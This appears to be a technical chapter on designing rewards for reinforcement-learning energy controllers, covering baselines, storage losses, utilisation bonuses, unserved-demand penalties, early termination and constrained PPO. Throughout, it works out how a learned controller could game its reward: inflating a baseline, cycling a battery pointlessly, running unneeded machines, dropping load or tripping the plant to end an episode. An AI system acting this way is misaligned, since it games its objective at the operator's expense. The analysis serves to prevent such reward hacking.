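This repair makes learning harder. Charging at 50 kW costs €500 on the first night and nothing extra on the second, because the peak is already 110 kW. The controller has to observe $M_t$ and the time left in the month to account for this difference. Early in training, PPO picks commands almost at random, so it will probably charge at full power on the first simulated day. The peak term then stays at zero for the rest of the month, and most of the data contain no information about peaks. Starting some simulated months with a low peak and only a few days left would help, but would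 complicate the simulator.

A cost term can also overlook conversion losses. The dairy-farm reward, as printed, uses the same power for charging and discharging and deducts nothing for the energy lost in between. Unless the simulator accounts for the loss elsewhere, it counts a kWh bought at €0.10 and used at €0.11 as a gain of 1 cent. With the example battery, only 0.81 kWh would come back, worth 8.9 cents, so the factory would lose 1.1 cents. Storage in this battery pays only if the price rises by more than 23%. Calculating the cost from the energy measured at the grid meter includes these losses automatically.

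### Savings against a baseline the controller can raise

Some rewards are based on savings instead of subtracting costs. They compare how much energy the site bought with a baseline, an estimate of how much it would have bought otherwise. If the baseline comes from the site's own recent consumption, a controller can earn more reward by first consuming more to raise the baseline.

Suppose the example factory already stores its surplus solar energy and buys 71.4 kWh each evening. A new reward subtracts the energy bill as before and adds a bonus for every evening kWh below the average of the month's first five days. The controller leaves the battery idle for those five days, so the factory buys 120 kWh each evening and spends an extra €72.90. The controller then resumes normal operation and collects the bonus on 48.6 kWh of apparent savings a day for the remaining 25 days, or 1,215 kWh altogether.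 This increases the month's reward if the bonus exceeds €0.06 per kWh. At a bonus of €0.30, equal to the evening price, the reward rises by €291.60, although the factory has spent more on energy and gained nothing.

Two paper mills in Maine did much the same in 2007. The grid operator for New England ran a programme that paid large customers to draw less power on weekdays. A customer offered a reduction for the next day, and if the operator accepted, it paid for the difference between the customer's baseline and its metered draw. The initial baseline was the average draw between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over five business days. Later baselines followed recent consumption but excluded any day with an accepted offer. A customer whose offers were accepted every day therefore kept its initial baseline.

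The mill at Rumford needed about 95 MW and normally generated almost all of it on site. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill cut its own generation by 30 to 40 MW during the five baseline days and bought replacement power for $120,000, which it expected to recover within a week. It then resumed normal operation and offered a reduction every weekday, nearly always at the lowest permitted price. Over about six months, New England's electricity customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never took place. The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud.

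The smaller mill at Lincoln turned its generator down by 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each baseline day and turned it up again just after 6 p.m. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), this cost about $10,000 and led to payments of $445,901. Lincoln settled on the same terms, admitting the facts but not the fraud. Its income from the programme stopped in February 2008, when the grid operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh. At the higher price, offers would succeed less often and baselines would catch up with actual consumption, but the operator also turned away honest customers who could have cut their demand for less than $121.

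A baseline that updates regularly can also be gamed. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes a plant in Indiana that Linde, an industrial gas company, ran under a different grid operator. That operator calculated the baseline using days from the previous 45, normally leaving out days with accepted offers. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set the baseline for the next 38 days. From 2020 it also ran some equipment solely to raise its electricity use, and vented the resulting gases into the air. Linde agreed to give up $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation.

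People planned all three schemes, but a learned controller would face the same incentive. PPO could find such a scheme by trial and error if each training run covered both the baseline days and the paid days. It could not do so with single-day runs, because the extra cost and the later gain would fall in different runs.

The best-known repair is to calculate the baseline from quantities that the controller cannot change. *Data-driven battery operation for energy arbitrage using rainbow deep reinforcement learning* (Harrold, Cao and Fan, 2021) does this for a simulated microgrid based on data from Keele University in England. Its reward is the energy cost without a battery minus the cost with one. In early trials with the plain cost as the reward, the agent did not learn properly because the reward rose and fell with demand and the weather. Using the cost without a battery as a baseline removes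 much of that variation without changing how policies rank, because the baseline is the same for all of them.

That holds only while the controller has no influence over demand. In an hour when the factory buys from the grid, the baseline purchase is the load minus the solar output, $L_t - P^{\text{PV}}_t$. The actual purchase adds the charging power $c_t$ and subtracts the discharging power $d_t$. The savings reward is the price times the difference:

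$$p_t\left[(L_t - P^{\text{PV}}_t) - (L_t - P^{\text{PV}}_t + c_t - d_t)\right] = p_t(d_t - c_t)$$

The load cancels out of this reward, so if the controller can also switch machines on, running an unneeded machine does not lower the reward, even though the factory pays for the electricity. A plant with flexible machines needs a baseline based on the production schedule, or a reward that subtracts the full bill.

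Past data can also provide a baseline if the new controller didn't influence them. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) estimate a hotel's energy use with a model fitted only to days when the old control system ran the building. The model goes out of date as the building and its equipment change, and updating it requires returning control to the old system for a while.

### Curtailment or all lost energy

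Waste can mean curtailment alone, or curtailment plus the energy lost in the battery. The choice matters because storing surplus power reduces curtailment but adds battery losses. The following table uses the factory's original four hours and adds a policy that leaves the battery idle and runs unneeded machines on the surplus solar power. Battery throughput is the energy charged plus the energy delivered.

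| Policy | Bill (€) | Curtailed (kWh) | Curtailed plus battery losses (kWh) | Battery throughput (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle battery | 36.00 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Store surplus | 21.42 | 0 | 11.4 | 108.6 |
| Store surplus, buy cheap power | 15.70 | 0 | 19 | 181 |
| Idle battery, run unneeded machines | 36.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the waste term counts only curtailment, a controller can reduce it by cycling the battery, which loses energy as heat. On a brighter day, solar power is 100 kW in both of the first two hours, the load is 40 kW and the battery starts full. If the battery stays idle, the factory curtails 60 kWh in each hour, or 120 kWh in total. If the battery instead supplies the load in the first hour, the factory curtails all 100 kWh of solar energy in that hour. It then curtails only 10.6 kWh in the second hour, because recharging the battery takes 49.4 kWh. Total curtailment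 falls to 110.6 kWh, but only because the battery has lost the other 9.4 kWh as heat.

Total curtailment falls by 9.4 kWh to 110.6 kWh, but that energy was lost in conversion. The bill is unchanged, the load is still met and the battery ends the two hours full again. At a weight of €0.05 per curtailed kWh, the controller's reward rises by €0.47. It would still come out ahead unless battery wear cost more than about half a cent per kWh of throughput.

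Planning models for national power systems contain the same loophole. *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2021) studies models that find the cheapest power system with a required share of renewable energy. In its example, demand in one hour is 100 MWh and more renewable power than that is available. Storage with 80% efficiency charges 10 MWh and discharges 8 MWh within the same hour, which raises renewable generation from 100 to 102 MWh. If the target ignores storage losses, the extra 2 MWh counts towards it without reaching any customer, so the model can meet the target with fewer wind turbines.

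Developers of a dozen established European models confirmed to Kittel and Schill that they had seen this effect. It can distort results considerably. In a simplified model of the German power sector with an 80% renewable target, carbon emissions were 25% higher when the target ignored storage losses than when it counted them in full. Some of that difference arises because a target that ignores losses is also easier to meet. Kittel and Schill describe the cycling as a modelling artefact unrelated to how people operate real storage. A learned controller, however, would send the same cycling commands to a real battery.

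In the models, raising the penalty for curtailment increased cycling. At very high penalties, cycling appeared even in versions whose renewable target counted all the losses, because the penalty applied to curtailment but not to energy lost in storage.

The waste term has to count conversion losses at the same rate as curtailment. On the bright day, the 9.4 kWh saved from curtailment then becomes 9.4 kWh of losses, so the controller gains nothing. But this also penalises useful storage. In the table, buying cheap power for the evening saves €5.72 and adds 7.6 kWh of losses. If the weight on waste exceeds about €0.75 per kWh (5.72 divided by 7.6), the controller stops buying cheap power and the factory pays €5.72 more per day.

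Kittel and Schill accept a similar drawback in their recommendation. They advise modellers to count storage losses in full, although a model with an 80% renewable energy target then builds a system with about 81.2% by the more common definition. That difference matters little to a planner, but for a factory whose reward puts a high weight on waste, the lost trading can be worth more than the energy saved.

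### Energy used for nothing

The last policy in the table has no waste under either definition because it runs machines that nobody needs. This heats the machines but does nothing else for the factory. The policy still scores €3.00 more than curtailing the surplus when waste is weighted at €0.05 per kWh, and it scores higher at any positive weight.

While the battery has room, storing the surplus normally scores even higher than running unneeded machines, because it lowers the bill by €14.58. It also puts 108.6 kWh of throughput on the battery. If the reward includes a charge for battery wear, running unneeded machines scores higher than storage once that charge exceeds about €0.134 per kWh of throughput (14.58 divided by 108.6). The weight on curtailment does not affect this threshold, because both policies reduce curtailment to zero. At such a high wear cost, the sensible choice would be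 to leave the battery idle and curtail the solar energy, which costs the factory nothing.

The Australian hydrogen microgrid had a wear charge of only A$0.01 per kWh, so a typical wear charge leaves a wide margin in favour of storing surplus energy, but that margin disappears when the battery is full. On the bright day, most of the surplus must be either curtailed or used at once, and running unneeded machines earns more reward than curtailing, whatever the wear charge.

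Counting conversion losses stopped the pointless cycling, but it makes this problem worse. Storing the surplus now incurs a penalty for 11.4 kWh of losses, while running the unneeded machines incurs none. At a penalty weight above about €1.28 per kWh (€14.58 divided by 11.4 kWh), running the machines scores higher than storing the surplus, even when battery wear costs nothing.

To close this loophole, the reward must count energy as useful only when it serves work that someone requested. Ali, Shaw and Mason do something like this for the dairy farm's water heater. At the end of each day, the controller gains 10 points if the heater ran for exactly the required number of hours and loses 10 if it ran for more or less. Running the heater for extra hours just to use up solar power would therefore leave the controller 20 points worse off.

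Other reward terms can cancel such a check. In the printed formula for the same heater, every hour with the heater on scores 8 points more than an hour with it off, whether or not the farm still needs hot water. Leaving aside the cost of electricity, three unneeded hours of heating would earn 24 points and more than offset the points lost at the end of the day. The accompanying text links these scores to preferred times of day, which would limit the problem if the software does the same.

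A check based on requested work also depends on a complete schedule. If the factory could usefully cool a cold store ahead of a hot afternoon, but nobody had scheduled it, the reward would count that cooling as waste. If the operator has no reason to care about curtailment beyond its cost, it is simpler to leave out the waste term. In the table, storing energy already scores better than leaving the battery idle when the reward uses only the bill.

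Some reward functions define waste as consumption above a target and add a bonus for staying below it. For example, a valve might let chilled water into a room that takes 8 kWh of electricity per hour to keep comfortable, at €0.10 per kWh. The target is 10 kWh per hour, and the bonus is €0.05 for each kWh below it. With the valve open as needed, the cost is €0.80 and the bonus is €0.10, for an hourly reward of −€0.70. With the valve shut, the cost is zero and the bonus is €0.50. Shutting the valve therefore earns a higher reward unless the penalty for an overheated room is more than €1.20 per hour.

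This is why Ali, Rehman and colleagues set the bonus for low consumption to zero in their hotel's valve controller and penalised only consumption above the target. The target must be set carefully, because a loose one gives no incentive to save and a tight one encourages the controller to shut the valve again. Removing the bonus still leaves the €0.80 saving on the bill, so the reward also needs a discomfort penalty above that amount. For the example factory's machines, a bonus of €0.05 for low consumption likewise raises the threshold for the unserved-demand penalty from €0.30 to €0.35 per kWh.

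### Paying for battery use

A controller can earn a utilisation term by charging and discharging a battery needlessly. An engineer might add the term because an expensive battery that sits idle looks like a bad investment.

Suppose the price $p$ stays the same from one hour to the next, and the reward pays a bonus $b$ for each kWh of throughput. For every kWh that goes in, the battery later delivers $\eta$, its round-trip efficiency. The throughput is $1+\eta$, so the bonus is $b(1+\eta)$. The factory buys one extra kWh while charging and avoids buying $\eta$ while discharging, so the cost is $p(1-\eta)$. Pointless cycling pays when

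$$b(1+\eta) > p(1-\eta)$$

For the example factory, with $\eta = 0.81$ and a price of €0.10, the threshold bonus is 0.10 × 0.19 / 1.81, or about €0.0105 per kWh.

Suppose the bonus is 2 cents per kWh charged or discharged, and the load is a steady 60 kW throughout the eight-hour night. The battery charges with 50 kWh in one hour and delivers 40.5 kWh in the next, four times over. Each pair of hours earns a bonus of €1.81 and wastes 9.5 kWh, worth €0.95. By morning, the reward is €3.44 higher and the bill is €3.80 higher, but the battery is only as full as the evening before. Charging at 50 kW also brings back the demand charge of €500 a month.

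The threshold depends on which energy earns the bonus. The four-term reward for the example factory paid 2 cents per kWh delivered and nothing for energy charged. Cycling is then profitable when $b\eta > p(1-\eta)$, so the threshold is about 2.3 cents for power at €0.10. The weight of 2 cents was below this threshold, but only by a third of a cent. For surplus solar energy, which costs nothing, any positive bonus makes cycling profitable. On the bright day, discharging 40 kWh and recharging would earn €0.80 from the utilisation term on top of the €0.47 for reduced curtailment.

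A more efficient battery lowers the threshold, because each pointless cycle wastes less energy. At 95% efficiency in each direction, the threshold falls to about half a cent per kWh of throughput. An operator who replaces a battery with a more efficient one and keeps the same reward could therefore trigger cycling that would not have increased the reward before.

A public subsidy in Northern Ireland had the same flaw. From 2012, the Renewable Heat Incentive paid businesses for each kWh of heat from boilers burning fuel such as wood pellets. Burning extra fuel was profitable whenever the subsidy exceeded the fuel cost. *RHI* (2020), an explainer from the British broadcaster ITV, puts the subsidy for the most common boilers at 5.9 pence per kWh and the fuel at 4.39 pence, a profit of 1.51 pence whether or not anyone needed the heat. The Northern Ireland Audit Office (2022) concluded that the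 scheme had inadvertently encouraged businesses to burn more for this reason.

Heavy battery use doesn't show that dispatch is good, even when the reward includes no bonus for it. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Manufacturing with Integrated Microgrid*, Ballouch, Souissi and Raiss El-Fenni (2026) trained controllers for a simulated factory with a wind turbine, a generator and a battery that, like the one in the example, returns 81% of the energy put into it. Their PPO controller cycled the battery rapidly between 10% and 90% full, while one trained with soft actor-critic kept it between 25% and 60%.

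The reward did not count battery wear, so it did not penalise PPO's deep cycles. Ballouch and colleagues estimate that cycling this deep could shorten the battery's life by 30–40% compared with shallow cycling. PPO used the battery more heavily but scored lower on the written reward, with an average of 5,182 against 5,991, so its deep cycling was not reward hacking. A utilisation bonus would have rewarded PPO for the heavier battery use.

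The simplest fix is to remove the bonus, but PPO then loses an early training signal, because a battery earns its saving hours after it charges. An engineer can keep some of that signal by giving the bonus only for energy delivered during expensive hours. In the example factory, a controller could then earn the bonus from needless cycling only by buying power at €0.30 in one evening hour and delivering it in the next. This would increase its total reward only if the bonus exceeded about 7 cents per delivered kWh, three times the earlier threshold. But someone has to update the list of expensive hours whenever the tariff changes, and the controller earns no bonus for useful discharging at other times, such as lowering a morning peak.

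Another option is to replace the bonus with a small charge on throughput. This also discourages unnecessary cycling, which can occur even without a bonus. Kittel and Schill point out that when storage costs nothing to use and surplus energy is free, cycling and curtailment score equally, so an optimiser may do either. They nevertheless advised against raising storage costs artificially, because real operating costs are low and an inflated figure can discourage useful storage.

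*Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (Parzen, Kittel and colleagues, 2022) was more favourable than earlier work. It concluded from 124 simulations that a minimum operating cost can greatly reduce the cycling. The right cost depended on which components it applied to and on how precisely the software solved the problem, and the cycling remained when the precision was set loosely. PPO may have a similar difficulty because it estimates the value of each command from noisy samples, and the noise can easily hide a charge of a fraction of a cent.

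In the example factory, a wide range of such charges would work. With no utilisation bonus and a weight of €0.05 on curtailment, about half a cent per kWh of throughput is enough to stop cycling on a bright day. Buying cheap power for the evening remains worthwhile until the charge reaches 7.9 cents. If the evening price fell from €0.30 to €0.15, that limit would drop to 1.2 cents, and a charge of 2 cents, which worked well under the old tariff, would stop all purchases of cheap power for the evening.

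## Meeting demand: penalties, constraints and early shutdown

The penalty for unserved demand, $w_D$, also has to stay above the tariff. Otherwise the controller can earn a higher reward by dropping load than by buying electricity to serve it. In the example factory, any weight below the evening price of €0.30 per kWh rewards dropping load in the evening.

Some factories buy power at prices that change every hour. Suppose the penalty weight is €1 per kWh of unmet demand, and the price rises to €1.50 per kWh for one hour while the battery is empty. Supplying the 60 kW load would cost €90, while dropping it would incur a €60 penalty, so the controller earns €30 more reward by shutting the factory down. If each kWh supports €5 of production, the factory loses €300 of output to avoid a €90 bill.

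A demand charge raises the threshold much further. Suppose a factory is drawing 60 kW one evening, its highest draw this month, and an extra machine needs 10 kW for an hour. At €10 per kW, running the machine adds €100 to the demand charge and €3 to the energy bill, so the controller will leave it off at any weight below €10.30 per kWh. That may well be the right decision, because the machine's output is worth only €50 at €5 per kWh, and a weight high enough to guarantee supply in every hour would make the factory pay €103 for it.

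The weight should therefore equal the operator's cost for each undelivered kWh. The highest price on the tariff is only a check on that figure. If the weight is below that price, the controller will sometimes stop production to save on power, and someone should confirm that the operator wants this.

### The value of lost load

Power planners also put a price on failure. They call it the value of lost load (VoLL), the economic damage from each kWh that customers needed and did not receive. Franzmann, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Renewable*, describe how the European Union has used it since 2019 to work out how much shortage a country should accept:

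$$\text{LOLE}_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\text{CONE}}{\text{VoLL}}$$

The loss of load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of hours of shortage in a year. The cost of new entry (CONE) is the yearly cost of one more kW of capacity. In each hour of shortage, that extra kW would deliver one kWh and prevent damage equal to the VoLL. If backup capacity costs €50 per kW a year and the VoLL is €5 per kWh, adding capacity is worth the cost only until the LOLE falls to 10 hours a year.

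The cheapest plan thus includes some unserved demand. When Franzmann's team modelled a fully renewable Europe in 2050, the cheapest system left 0.03% of demand unserved. The shortages fell mostly on countries with a low assumed value of lost load. Countries with a value below €3 per kWh had up to about 0.5% of their demand unserved, while most of those above €5.50 had less than 0.001% unserved.

The pattern appeared even when Ukraine had enough power. During one eight-hour lull in the wind, it had 350 GWh more than it needed, but it exported 510 GWh and left 175 GWh of its own demand unserved. The model sent the power to Central Europe because the formula put a higher price on unserved demand there. Preventing almost all outages would have raised total system cost by only 0.17%, but the prices in the formula did not justify it.

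A factory controller with a separate weight for each machine would behave the same way. In a shortage, it would stop the machine with the lowest weight first, even if the solar panels were on that machine's own roof. If the designer guessed the weights, the choice of machine would also be a guess.

Published values are a rough guide at best. The averages that Franzmann and colleagues use are €4.10 per kWh for services, €4.30 for industry, €19.90 for households and €22.10 for farming. Analysts often calculate such figures by dividing the value a sector adds by the electricity it uses. *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024) cites a study for the EU's energy regulator which found that countries apply the method inconsistently, especially when they assess the value of lost load.

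A sector average can also be far off for a single machine. Suppose a kiln draws 60 kW and a ten-minute interruption ruins a batch worth €2,000. The kiln misses 10 kWh, so the damage is €200 per kWh, but a weight of €4.30 per kWh would give a penalty of only €43. If the interruption lasts an hour, the damage is still €2,000, or about €33 per kWh. No single price per kWh fits both cases. The reward needs a fixed charge for each interruption, plus a smaller charge per kWh for the production lost while the kiln is off.

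### When ending the run early pays

A price per kWh only works while the simulation keeps running. Many simulators end a training run, or episode, when the plant trips, meaning its protective devices disconnect it, and the controller then receives no more rewards. If the reward is a cost, every step is negative, so tripping early stops the losses.

The size of the penalty that prevents this follows from the discounted sum. Suppose each step costs $c$, the discount factor is $\gamma$ and $N$ steps remain. Running to the end is worth

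$$-c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}) = -c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

If a trip scores $-K$ and nothing follows, then running on is better only when

$$K > c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the right side is 21 for a 24-step episode and 63 for a 100-step one, and it approaches 100 as episodes get longer. A penalty of 50 would therefore be large enough for one-day episodes with hourly steps but too small for month-long ones. Raising the discount factor to 0.999, which helps a controller plan its storage, raises the limit for long episodes from 100 to 1,000.

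PPO's surprise term, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, shows how strong the incentive to shut down early is. In a long episode with a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ is about −100, so an ordinary step gives −1 − 99 + 100 = 0. A trip ends the episode, so the software sets $V(s_{t+1})$ to zero. Without a penalty, the surprise is then about +100, and PPO makes the command that caused the trip more likely.

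This calculation uses the current policy's cost per step, which is high early in training because the policy is still poor. If nearly random commands cost 5 per step, $V$ is near −500. A trip with a penalty of 150 then counts as 350 better than carrying on, although a trained controller would do better by carrying on. PPO may learn to trip before it learns to run the plant, and once most episodes end after a few steps, it has little data for learning anything else. It is safer to base the penalty on the highest possible cost per step, as Henry and Ernst do for a grid collapse.

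The formula has to use the discount factor that the software actually applies. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) found that a widely available office-building simulator passes its own discount of 0.9 to the training software, which multiplies it by the 0.99 that the user has set. With the resulting discount of 0.891, the controller looks ahead about nine steps, or 46 minutes, instead of more than eight hours, and the limit on $K$ falls from 100 to about 9. A penalty of 20, chosen by trial and error, would then prevent early trips, but it would be far too small if the discount were later corrected.

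A very large penalty isn't always enough, because a controller has to experience a failure to learn from it. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Bus Charging Schedules Relying on Real Data-Driven Targets*, point out that buses run out of charge so rarely in training that the penalty for it is hard to learn from. They use one policy to set a target charge for each stop and another to choose the charging power that reaches it. For a factory, it may be enough to start some episodes close to a failure, for example with an empty battery just before the evening peak.

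Other researchers mostly avoid negative rewards. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) train PPO to switch connections in a small simulated transmission network. An episode ends if the grid blacks out or any customer goes without power. They warn that an agent with heavily negative rewards could learn to crash the grid early, so they keep the reward mostly positive and never above 1.

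For a normal step, their printed formula reduces to the power customers receive divided by the power generated, because the electricity price cancels out. If generators produce 100 MW and 97 MW arrives, the score is 0.97. Keeping the grid up for another step therefore adds almost a full point, while cutting losses from 3% to 2% adds 0.01, so the agent has a far stronger incentive to keep the grid up than to run it efficiently. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues did not train on a negative reward for comparison, so their results cannot show how much the positive one helped.

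A bonus for each step and a penalty for tripping are two ways of writing the same incentive. Suppose every step before a trip at time $T$ earns an extra $b$. The discounted bonuses add up to

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Apart from a constant that is the same for every policy, a bonus of $b$ for each step before a trip is equivalent to a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the trip, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step has the same effect as a penalty of 100. The bonus gives PPO a signal at every step, which helps when failures are rare. But if an episode also ends when the work is finished, the bonus can reward the controller for never finishing.

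Ending the episode at the first unmet load also removes any difference between small and large failures. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues say that their setup leaves out the value of lost load, so one disconnected customer counts the same as a national blackout. That may suit a transmission operator, but a factory recovers from most trips within hours. A factory simulator can keep running, with the load unserved until the plant restarts. At €5 per kWh, a two-hour restart of a 60 kW factory costs €600, and the agent can no longer avoid later costs by causing a trip. The storage task in *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) likewise always runs for its full 24 hours and charges for unmet demand as it occurs.

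### A budget instead of a price

An operator may know how much failure is acceptable without knowing what it costs. A constraint lets the engineer set that limit directly. Training then maximises the expected reward $J_r$, subject to the expected total of an unwanted quantity, $J_c$, staying at or below the limit $d$. For the factory, $J_c$ could be the expected unserved energy per day, with $d$ set to 2 kWh.

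The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable weight, or multiplier. (Most papers write it as λ, which PPO already uses for another setting, so it is $\mu$ here.) Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_r - \mu\,(J_c - d)$$

and after each batch of data it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\mu + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_c - d),\; 0,\; \mu_{\max}\right)$$

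Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the measured or estimated violation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\mu_{\max}$ is a ceiling. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy is within budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". In the factory, it is a $w_D$ that the software tunes automatically.

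PPO needs few changes for this. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps a vehicle's average power within a budget, replaces the advantage in PPO's objective with $\hat{A}^r_t - \mu \hat{A}^c_t$, where $\hat{A}^r_t$ is the advantage for reward and $\hat{A}^c_t$ the advantage for power drawn. A separate value network can predict each part. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) uses one network for the reward and others for voltage and line loading, so the networks' training targets do not shift every time a multiplier changes.

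In the example factory, the multiplier starts at €0.10 per kWh and $\alpha$ is 0.001. For simplicity, assume that the controller finds the best policy after every adjustment. At €0.10 it stores the surplus and leaves the remaining 71.4 kWh of demand unserved. This is 69.4 kWh over budget, so the update raises the multiplier to about €0.17. Filling the battery with cheap power now pays, because each kWh delivered costs only about €0.12, and unserved demand falls to 39 kWh. Four more adjustments raise the multiplier to about €0.32, which is above the evening price, so the controller serves the whole load.

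The factory is 2 kWh under budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.2 cents per adjustment. After nine adjustments it drops below €0.30, and the controller again stops buying evening power. One day with 39 kWh unserved pushes the multiplier back up, and the cycle repeats about every 19 or 20 adjustments. Unserved demand averages 2 kWh, as specified, but the controller achieves this by serving all demand most of the time and occasionally shutting down much of the evening shift.

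Real training is less abrupt because PPO changes the policy gradually, but oscillation is a known weakness of the method. The update adds up past errors, so it tends to overshoot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, which also responds to the current error and its rate of change, as many industrial controllers do.

The bigger limitation is that the method constrains only an expected total, so it doesn't limit the shortage at any particular moment. A budget that averages 2 kWh of unmet demand a day allows a complete blackout for one evening hour every 30 days. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) applies such a constraint to a group of buildings that can postpone their demand. It ensures that each building's demand is met in expectation over the long run, which permits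 long delays on any given day. Discounting can loosen the limit further because later shortages count for less, so the controller can appear to improve by postponing them.

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two requirements. One sets a budget for the expected total of violations. The other requires the probability of a violation to be zero at every step, so no saving can compensate for one. In simulated generator dispatch, plain PPO, trained only on operating cost, ran the system for £1.58 million a day, but it overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations and fell short of the required reserve capacity in 7%. PPO with multipliers eliminated the reserve shortfalls but still overloaded lines in 6% of evaluations, and it cost £3.50 million a day.

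That is more than twice the cost, and overloads still occurred. It is also more than the £2.89 million cost of a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first, though that rule ignores line limits. When Pan and colleagues reduced line capacity by 15%, the overload rate with the multipliers rose from 6% to 16%. The multipliers adjust only during training, so the penalty does not rise if conditions get harder once the policy is in use.

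Other methods have similar trouble. Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight constrained learning methods on scheduling, dispatch and storage problems, most of which an ordinary optimisation solver can solve without breaking any limit. The most reliable method stayed within its violation budget in five of the environments, and the two based on PPO did so in three each. In several tasks, a small change in a command can make a schedule impossible, so the multipliers are updated from a very noisy signal.

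Pan's team also describes Sauté PPO, an alternative that adds the remaining budget to the observation and otherwise trains as usual. The policy can then act more cautiously as the budget runs out. An absolute limit, such as a cable's rating, needs a separate check that blocks or corrects any forbidden commands from the policy.

### Soft and hard comfort limits on a heat pump

Most studies that compare a penalty with a constraint also change the learning method, so it is hard to tell how much the choice between them matters. Liebeskind and colleagues separated the two effects in a November 2026 experiment on heating, where the demand to be met is a comfortable room temperature. They simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a family of five, underfloor heating and a heat pump that the controller adjusts every 15 minutes. The permitted temperature range, centred on 22.5°C, was 1 to 6 degrees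 wide while the family was at home and wider when they were out.

In the soft version, the controller minimised energy use plus a weight $w$ times the number of degrees outside the range. The researchers tested twelve values of $w$, from 0.02 to 2. The hard version allowed no violations. They tried both versions with MPC and with two learning methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Unlike PPO, SAC and DDPG store and reuse old experience.

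The weights are easier to judge when converted to electrical power. Given the way the experiment scales energy, a weight of 1 makes one degree outside the range count as much as drawing 4 kW of electricity in this house. The lowest weight, 0.02, makes a degree count as much as only 80 watts. At that weight the best policy was to leave the heating off, and the house averaged about 7 degrees outside the permitted range over two weeks. This is the same problem as the factory's dropped load. MPC began to heat only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, or roughly 300 to 400 watts per degree, and the learners began at somewhat lower weights.

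The weight affected energy use mainly between about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, comfort kept improving with little increase in energy use. As the weight rose from 0.375 to 2, the learners' violations fell by a factor of about seven, while their energy use rose by 5% and 9%.

The following table gives averages over three two-week test periods. A kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour.

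| Controller | Version | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional thermostat control | – | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | soft, $w$ = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | soft, $w$ = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | soft, $w$ = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At a weight of 2, the three soft controllers differed by about 2% in energy use. Switching to the hard version increased energy use by 7% with MPC and by 33% and 30% with the two learners. The weight and the formulation thus affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. The hard controllers still broke the limits. DDPG used 30% more energy but reduced its violations by only 11%, which for this house is about 75 kWh of extra energy for each kelvin-hour avoided, compared with about 13 kWh for MPC.

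The learners used extra energy because their budget $d$ was zero. A violation cannot be negative, so $\hat{J}_c - d$ could never fall below zero and the multiplier could never decrease. It would have stopped rising if some policy had avoided all violations, but none could, because some episodes started with the house already outside the range and the house had no cooling. In every run the multiplier rose to the ceiling of 100 that the researchers had set.

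The hard version was therefore a soft version with a weight of about 100, fifty times the highest of the twelve. At that weight, one degree outside the range counts as much as drawing 400 kW. When the researchers trained ordinary soft learners at a weight of 100, DDPG used 2.5% more energy than its hard version and SAC about 10% more. The 30% figure also depends on the ceiling they chose. MPC's hard version also used a large weight, 1,000, but raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 changed MPC's energy use by only 0.7%. In MPC, any weight above a certain threshold gives the same plan as a strict constraint, if a plan without violations exists. The example factory has such a threshold at €0.30, and every $w_D$ above it gives the same dispatch.

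A factory controller with a budget of zero unserved demand would run into the same ceiling. If the simulator includes grid outages that no policy can bridge, some demand always goes unserved. Even without outages, PPO will occasionally drop load during training because it picks commands partly at random. The multiplier would keep rising, and the controller would spend more and more on avoiding shortages it cannot prevent. A budget slightly above the unavoidable shortfall lets the multiplier settle. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that this changes the requirement from no violation at any step to a limit on the total violation.

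The experiment covers one house in one climate, with perfect weather forecasts. MPC also received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, an advantage the learners did not have. MPC mostly offered the better trade-off between energy and comfort in the two cold test periods, while SAC did in the mildest period.

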